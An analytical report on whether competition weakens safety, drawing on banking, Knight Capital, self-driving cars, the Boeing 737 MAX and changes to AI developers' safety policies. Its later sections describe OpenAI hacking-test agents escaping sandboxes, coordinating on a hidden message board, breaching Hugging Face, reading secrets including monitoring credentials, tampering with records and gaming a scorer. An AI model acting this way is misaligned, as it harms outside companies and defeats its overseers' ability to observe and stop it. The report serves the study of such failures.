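Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risks. The argument that it does, which VoxEU traces to a 1990 paper by Michael Keeley, is that competition reduces a bank's future profits, so the bank has less to lose if it fails. Suppose a risky loan would add $10 million to a bank's expected profit but carries a 5% chance of ruining the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth $300 million, the risk of ruin costs it $15 million on average, and it should refuse the loan. If new rivals cut that value to $100 million, the risk costs only $5 million, and it should make the loan.

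John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló made the opposing argument in 2005. They argued that competition makes a bank's borrowers safer by lowering interest rates. A bank with little competition charges higher interest, so its borrowers need riskier projects to repay their loans. Competition can also drive out badly run banks. Carlson and Mitchener, in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, found that when large American banks opened branches in new places in the 1920s and 1930s, the extra competition forced weak banks to close.

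The best test comes from nineteenth-century American banking, which Carlson, Correia and Luck study in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. The law required a new bank in a town of more than 6,000 people to start with twice as much of its owners' money as one in a smaller town. It was therefore cheaper to open a rival bank in a town of 5,900 people than in one of 6,100, though the towns were otherwise much alike. They found that banks in the towns that were easier to enter lent more and the local economies grew more, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default.

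Most other studies lack such a clean comparison, and their results vary. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little overall connection between competition and stability. Researchers can measure competition by the number of banks or their profit margins, and stability by bank failures or the share of bad loans, and the results depended partly on which measures they chose. The effect also seems to differ between countries. For example, competition tends to encourage more risk where the state insures deposits generously, because depositors have little reason to avoid a reckless bank.

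Some of these findings are compatible. Competition could make individual banks fail more often while leaving the banking system stronger, because the failures remove the worst banks. That would offer little reassurance about AI, where one developer's failure could harm everyone before competition forced that developer out of the market.

Keeley's argument suggests that whether pressure changes a developer's decisions depends on how much the developer has to lose. A leading AI company whose shareholders expect enormous profits could lose a great deal in a disaster, while a developer that is falling behind has less to lose and may gamble. Governments have mostly responded to banking crises by requiring every bank to keep more of its owners' money at risk. This works because regulators can roughly measure a bank's losses, but they have no comparable measure of the harm an AI developer could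 do to other people.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. It had updated its automated trading software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which opened on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, described what happened next in a 2013 order.

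The update reused a software switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new code on only seven of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server started the old function, which kept buying and selling because a later software change had broken the check for whether an order was complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

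According to the SEC, Knight's control failed in several ways. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to correct the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old function there too. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop trading when its total exposure became too large.

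The Knight case is strong evidence that an operator can lose control of an automated system, but it does little to show that competition was the reason. Knight had only about a month between the SEC's approval of the programme and its opening day, and a firm that was not ready could have lost orders to its rivals. But the SEC did not find that Knight had skipped a check for that reason, and other firms met the same date without a similar disaster. The unused code had also been on Knight's servers for nine years, so it was not there because of haste in July 2012.

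Knight suffered severely in the market. Investors had to rescue it within days, and it merged with a rival the next year. The SEC also fined it $12 million under a rule that already required every broker to have automatic limits, but the regulator enforced that rule against Knight only after the firm had lost the money.

Knight's failure was unusually easy to see, because every trade appeared in public prices and Knight bore most of the losses. If an AI agent copied a company's customer records to the wrong place for 45 minutes, the company might not notice for months, and its customers would bear much of the harm.

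### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are closer to AI agents, since they perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. But its software kept changing how it classified her, and each time it lost track of where she was heading.

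Uber had also weakened the means of stopping the car. It had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard, and it had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The last safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two people to one in each test car. It had cameras that could show whether drivers were paying attention, but it rarely checked the recordings.

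The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. These findings show that specific decisions made the system harder to control, and that an operator then lost control of it. They do not show that rivals prompted those decisions. Uber was behind Waymo, Google's sister company, and had reason to hurry, but a company with no rivals would also save money by paying one person per car instead of two.

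After the crash Uber stopped testing for nine months. It then put a second person back in each car, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system switched on. None of these changes needed new technology, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why Uber hadn't made them before the crash.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was competing directly with Waymo in San Francisco when one of Cruise's driverless cars seriously injured a pedestrian on October 2, 2023. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

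Cruise made matters worse by failing to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm concentrated on how Cruise had dealt with officials, and did not establish that the race with Waymo had made the car less safe. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and cited the increasingly competitive market as one reason.

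Waymo expanded more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its first fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's own researchers later compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

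Cruise and Waymo faced the same regulators in the same city, and each was the other's main rival, so competition alone cannot explain why Cruise withdrew and Waymo kept growing. But Waymo had started years earlier. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead, and Waymo may have been in that position. Three companies are also too few to separate the effects of caution from those of experience, money and luck.

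The comparison shows that a cautious company can survive and win. However, this one had help from California, which took its less careful competitor off the road within weeks. The state could do this because a crash on a public street leaves an injured person, witnesses and a police report. If a developer loses control of a model inside its own offices, people outside the company may not know.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

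Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew did not know it existed. The second crew knew and tried to switch it off, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they could not correct its course by hand. In 2020 the U.S. House transportation committee published a long investigation that makes it possible to separate several causes.

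In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul plane with more efficient engines. The next summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it quickly chose to put bigger engines on the 737 instead. Those engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. The committee concluded that the need to compete with the A320neo had put the programme under great financial pressure. Of these disasters, this one offers the best evidence that a rival changed a company's decisions.

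Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training, so it had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. Competition made the promise more valuable, but airlines would have wanted cheaper training even if Boeing had been a monopolist. Competition also doesn't explain why Boeing relied on one sensor when the plane carried two. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds.

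**Weak regulation.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency did not fully understand MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

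Airbus is a useful comparison because it faced the same rivalry. Its A320neo also got larger engines but had no similar series of crashes. The A320 had more room under its wings and more modern controls, so Airbus had an easier engineering problem. Competition seems to have been dangerous for Boeing because its quickest answer to Airbus was technically awkward and because the regulator did not catch the mistakes.

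Customers did little to correct the problem. In June 2019, while the MAX was grounded around the world, the owner of British Airways announced that it intended to buy 200 of the planes. Airbus had a waiting list of several years, and no third company made a comparable plane. Governments ended the danger by grounding the fleet. They let it fly again only after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to let pilots override it. In the United States, the grounding lasted 20 months, and the FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

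### Speed, visibility and recall

The industries differ in how quickly harm builds up and who notices it, which affects how well we can use each one to predict what would happen with AI.

| Case | How fast the harm built up | How others found out | Who bore most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient car inspections | Over years | Statistics and undercover checks | People breathing the air |
| Risky bank lending | Over months or years | Defaults, often in a crisis | Owners, depositors and taxpayers |
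| Knight Capital | In 45 minutes | Strange share prices | Knight's shareholders |
| Uber and Cruise | In seconds | Police and vehicle recordings | Pedestrians |
| Boeing 737 MAX | In minutes on each flight | Crashes and flight recorders | Passengers and crew |

An AI agent acts far more slowly than Knight's software but faster than a person can review its work, and its failures may be as hard to detect as a lenient inspection. OpenAI did not link the attack on Hugging Face to its models until more than a week after the attack ended. No automated system in these older cases kept acting against outsiders for days without its operator knowing.

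AI developers also replace their products much faster than aircraft makers do. Boeing could fix the MAX and sell it for decades, so what investigators learned from the two crashes will protect passengers for a long time. An AI developer may replace a model before investigators understand why it failed.

Mistakes may also be harder to correct in AI. Regulators could ground all 387 MAX aircraft because they knew where each one was, and California could take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending a permit. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers almost as easily, if it is willing to. But once it has published a model's files, anyone may have a copy, and no regulator can withdraw every copy.

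## Have developers weakened safeguards because of their rivals?

Official investigators could read Boeing's and Knight Capital's internal records, but outsiders studying AI developers have to rely mostly on published policies, company statements and anonymous staff. These sources rarely show whether a developer that changed a promise also changed its practice, or whether a system became harder to control.

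The table lists six decisions that weakened a safeguard or a promise, or that critics think did.

| When | Decision | Reason the developer gave | Best explanation other than rivals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported April 2025 | OpenAI gives safety testers days instead of months | Automated tests are faster | Testing became more efficient | A practice |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system without comparable ones | The overall risk may have changed | One company's safeguards protect the public less once the same danger is available elsewhere | A promise |
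| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the insiders it must protect its models against | These insiders add little to the risk | The protection was hard to build in time | A promise |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Less careful rivals would set the pace | Some future safeguards looked technically impossible | A promise |
| Acknowledged July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic run tests without some safeguards | OpenAI underestimated its model | Testers want to see everything a model can do | A practice |
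| July 2026 | OpenAI divides up its work on catastrophic risk | Streamlining | Preparation for a share sale | An organisation chart; OpenAI disputes the rest |

The public accounts of these decisions contain no mention of a particular launch by a rival that prompted them. This is only weak evidence that rivals did not matter, because a developer with close competitors is under constant pressure.

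### Days instead of months

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing also had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models.

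OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations quicker, and this could account for much of the change. Fitting 180 days of tests into five would mean running 36 times as many a day, which is feasible for automated questions because many copies of a model can answer them at once. But a biologist who gets a worrying answer from a model may need weeks to test whether the method would work in a laboratory. Automation also doesn't explain why testing had fewer resources, although testers may undervalue the software that replaced some of their work.

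The comparison probably exaggerates the change in testing time. GPT-4 was a large advance on OpenAI's earlier models, while many later models were updates of ones that testers already knew. Comparing the typical testing time in each period would be fairer than comparing the longest with the shortest.

City AM described OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. This makes competition a plausible cause, but the eight people's testimony is much better evidence that testing got shorter than of why it did. It is also unclear how much the shorter tests missed, which OpenAI could find out by running the longer tests on a model it has released and counting the additional faults.

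### Promises that depend on rivals

Four days after the story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

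The third condition is weaker than it looks when several developers apply it. Suppose a rival's unprotected system raises the yearly chance of a severe attack by 1 percentage point. Another developer that relaxes its safeguards adds only 0.2 points, because most attackers would use the unprotected system anyway. If four developers did this, each could reasonably call its own addition small, but together they would raise the total increase from 1 point to 1.8. The least careful company determines how low the minimum set by the fourth condition is.

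The clause is also mainly about misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A weaker filter on questions about viruses would endanger the public without reducing operator control. Operator control could be reduced if the developer weakened safeguards on a model that helps to build its successor.

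OpenAI weakened one part of its safety framework and strengthened another in the same revision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also promised Safeguards Reports, which would explain how it protects a model and how well the protections work. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to publish these with each new model.

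The clause about rivals permits OpenAI to weaken safeguards, but adopting it did not remove any. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the same framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that this called for stronger safeguards.

Other developers had made similar reservations. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it can apply before any rival has released a dangerous system. Meta's framework of the same month included a test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model that gives attackers nothing beyond what a rival's model already offers would not meet that test, so a rival's careless release could loosen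 Meta's requirements even if Meta left its framework unchanged.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. The table compares the new version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) with the one it replaced (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

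| Situation | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot yet provide the safeguards a model needs | Find an equally protective temporary measure; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its files | Report the risk publicly; a duty to delay applies only in two cases that depend on competitors |
| A model in training is as capable as one that needs stricter security | Pause training until the security is ready | No general duty to pause |
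| A capable model might pursue goals its developer did not intend | Once it can do a junior researcher's job, explain how Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Publish its capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk; Anthropic expects to make a strong case for safety but does not guarantee it |
| A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | Anthropic may cite rivals' risks as a reason to proceed, but must publish a comparison with them |
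| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus public expert review of some risk reports |

The third row relates most directly to operator control because it concerns a model that might work against the company running it. Anthropic dropped its requirement to reduce that risk to an acceptable level and instead required a description of the risk.

This decision has the clearest link to competition of them all, because Anthropic gave rivals as a reason in the policy itself. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for what its rivals might do without accusing any of them of having done it.

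In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. In biology, the main example, models passed most of the quick tests, and more powerful models were already available by the time a slower laboratory trial finished. The American government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

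These reasons would apply to a monopolist too, but they explain only half of the change. Technical difficulty is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise a safeguard it cannot build, but it is not a reason to drop the promise to pause without it. A developer with no rivals could wait until the safeguard was ready, losing revenue but not falling behind. Anthropic's argument about rivals supplies the missing reason. But Anthropic also had a strong interest in continuing to sell better models, so it is hard to know how much the argument persuaded the company and how much it justified a decision the company would have made anyway.

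Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is less forgiving of the revision, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could point to a footnote in the old policy that allowed it to lower its safeguards because of a rival, but only if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The new policy removed the general promise before that had happened.

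Anthropic did not switch off any existing protection when it rewrote its policy. In May 2025 it had introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons and the theft of models, at what it called reasonable cost. The new policy commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic therefore strengthened at least one practice despite weakening a promise, though this practice again concerns misuse more than control.

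### When Anthropic would still wait

The 2026 policy includes two cases in which Anthropic would have to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could greatly accelerate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
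- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection.

In a third case, where one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to a delay.

The first commitment resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can take more care when its lead is larger. It also means the duty to delay disappears when the race is close, which is when the model predicts the most danger. The second commitment is hard to trigger, because one secretive or careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors covered by the commitment, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would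 have strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time.

Still, these commitments are some evidence for Anthropic's explanation. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to promise to wait when the excuse no longer applied. But Anthropic risks little by making the promise if it thinks neither case is likely.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it stated that it remained free to pause in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, not a substantive change. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the commitments about competitors, and Anthropic (2026)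 still listed it as current on December 2.

The July revision also changed what counts as a dramatic acceleration of AI research. If AI tools kept progress at 10 units a year when it would otherwise have fallen to 5 because researchers were running out of ideas, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, because the overall rate did not rise. Some of the external reviews and both duties to delay depend on the same threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because it wants to detect the beginning of rapid self-improvement, which it has found hard to define, and it did not mention rivals.

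In the same revision, Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and required only that at least 200 employees see them. It cited sensitive information and the company's growth as reasons. Fewer employees can now check the full evidence, but Anthropic must disclose in general terms when it removes material from the public version.

In an earlier, smaller revision on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard that it put into effect that same month. The standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's files. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that an attacker is more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees could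 steal it anyway. The timing suggests that Anthropic may also have been about to miss its original standard. If so, competition could have made it less willing to delay its next model, but nothing in its explanation indicates this.

Competition may also have spread such promises. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own 2023 policy, and that some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. The frameworks are better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's stories about job candidates, because they are public and dated. But the British government was also asking developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

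### Safeguards missing inside the companies

Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters at a briefing on September 29, 2026, that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" and that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, October 2026). He thought that missing cyber safeguards and too few deliberate attempts to make models misbehave were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but did not point to a specific case.

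Chan and his colleague Sam Manning had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on AI that speeds up its own development. The paper is about a future risk, so its co-authorship does not make the remarks an admission by either company. The companies' own earlier disclosures are better evidence. OpenAI said that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they broke into three companies during testing.

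These admissions support Chan's claim about tests, but they are weaker evidence about everyday internal deployment, where both companies use AI models to monitor their agents.

Developers also have a good reason to remove some safeguards in a test. If a model refuses every request to attack a computer, its developer won't find out whether it can carry out an attack. Anthropic's 2025 policy required some tests on models without the safety training that might hide their abilities. The need for an accurate test is a much weaker explanation for leaving out a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, since watching a model does not hide what it can do.

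Pachocki gave a different explanation for the monitoring. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Gioino writes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, so the two accounts may concern different monitors. Pachocki's explanation is believable, and a developer with no rivals could make the same mistake. Haste could still have contributed, because a developer that studies a model for less time is more likely to underestimate it.

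A second report about OpenAI that summer is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

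The disagreement matters if nobody combines the separate assessments, because a model that is good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than either skill alone suggests. Jain may well combine them. Even if the newspaper is right, the reported motive was to streamline the company before it sells shares. This commercial pressure comes from investors at least as much as from rivals, and a monopolist preparing to sell shares might do the same.

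OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in August. It now uses classifiers, small programs that read a model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI requires them during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor, and whenever Astra uses tools. It also paused training for about two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and to Astra's hacking skills. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

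The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a model needs, so with a fixed number of chips, a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks. A developer a month ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead, which gives it a reason to skip the monitoring that a monopolist would not have. There is no public evidence that OpenAI considered this monitoring before July and rejected it because of the extra computing. OpenAI adopted it in August, when its rivals were as close as before, so competition had at most made it easier to postpone the safeguard until something went wrong.

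## Have operators lost control of AI systems, and did competition contribute?

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is probably the best-documented case of an operator losing control of AI agents, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report about the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, came out the same day, and the two reports together describe in detail what the agents did. The evidence that competition helped cause the attack comes mostly from anonymous staff.

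### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

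Starting on July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. One of them found a way to leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages to the others. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active.

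Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read some private data and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face called the police before it knew whose agents they were.

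The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right flag, because they had worked out how the test generated flags, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether they had obtained it honestly. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and expected that check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

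The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" (quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). Redwood Research and METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

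### Did OpenAI lose control?

Some experts object to calling the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward told Scientific American that this was not really a case of AI "running amok". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the word shifts blame from the people who ran the experiment to the model.

Both may be right, but *The Missing Boundary* defines lost control without regard to the agents' motives. The attack meets that definition because the agents acted outside the limits OpenAI had set and changed something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupted them. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because OpenAI was able to shut the tests down.

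OpenAI had trouble with each of the four abilities that make up operator control.

| Ability | What happened |
|---|---|
| Direct | Agents with orders to attack practice software attacked real companies and OpenAI's own research network |
| Observe | OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended |
| Correct | OpenAI rebuilt the server that held the message board, and agents had a new board running within three days |
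| Stop | OpenAI began halting the tests about five and a half hours after the alert that exposed them |

OpenAI's ability to stop the agents held up best, but the company stopped them too late to protect Hugging Face. In the hours between the alert on July 19 and the first shutdowns, other agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, which an agent might conceivably have used to interfere with later alarms.

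### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling an incident in July still did not understand the board's significance |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
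| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed the server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | The security tool raised another alert | OpenAI halted the tests and recognised its agents' part in the attack |

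Different people at OpenAI therefore knew different parts of what was happening for more than six weeks before the break-in. The team that saw the board in May knew agents were communicating with one another. The leaders who dealt with the July outage knew somebody had broken into the server, but treated this mainly as a security flaw to fix.

Fixing the server removed the agents' first message board but not their tendency to use one. Mowshowitz points out in *What Happened* that OpenAI kept training models that had learned to use the first board. OpenAI confirms that the agents that built the second board had trained while the first existed. It also found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the prototype's training runs.

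Counting from the late-May observations, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

### What the outside investigators left out

Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their review did not cover the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned fixes.

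The missed warnings are the part of the story most relevant to competition, and the only official account of them is OpenAI's. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The investigators' report is good evidence about why agents joined the attack, but not about why managers left the tests unmonitored.

Their independence also had limits. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 of free computing for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its judgement calls. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI expressing concern about reports that it had restricted independent auditing. However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to give them more data, and METR says that, apart from redactions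 noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The reports also appear to disagree about whether agents tampered with the record. Redwood Research and METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if the investigators and OpenAI's monitors used different records. Either way, the agents tried to fool the automated scorer and seldom considered human reviewers.

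### Four causes

**Training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their environment.** OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the prototype's training runs.

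A small number of faulty tasks can teach agents to break rules. Suppose 1% of a million training tasks have no legitimate solution. If agents solve 2% of those with a forbidden break-in, training rewards 200 break-ins. Agents won't learn from those tasks to stop and report the fault unless the scoring also rewards that.

OpenAI inferred this cause from old transcripts. It has not reported retraining the prototype without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI attributes the faulty tasks it missed to unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of its training. A monopolist would have faulty tasks too, but a developer in less of a hurry might have caught more of them.

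**Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible.** The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks encouraged agents to cheat, although hard tasks might too. The impossible tasks had little to do with competition, since the test's developers included them by accident. But a model that gave up more easily would have been less dangerous. OpenAI trained the prototype for persistence because persistent models can solve complex problems, which also makes them easier to sell. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

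**Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.** OpenAI already monitored reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

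Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Competition is a more plausible influence on monitoring than on the impossible tasks, because monitoring uses computing power and staff time that a developer could spend on its next release.

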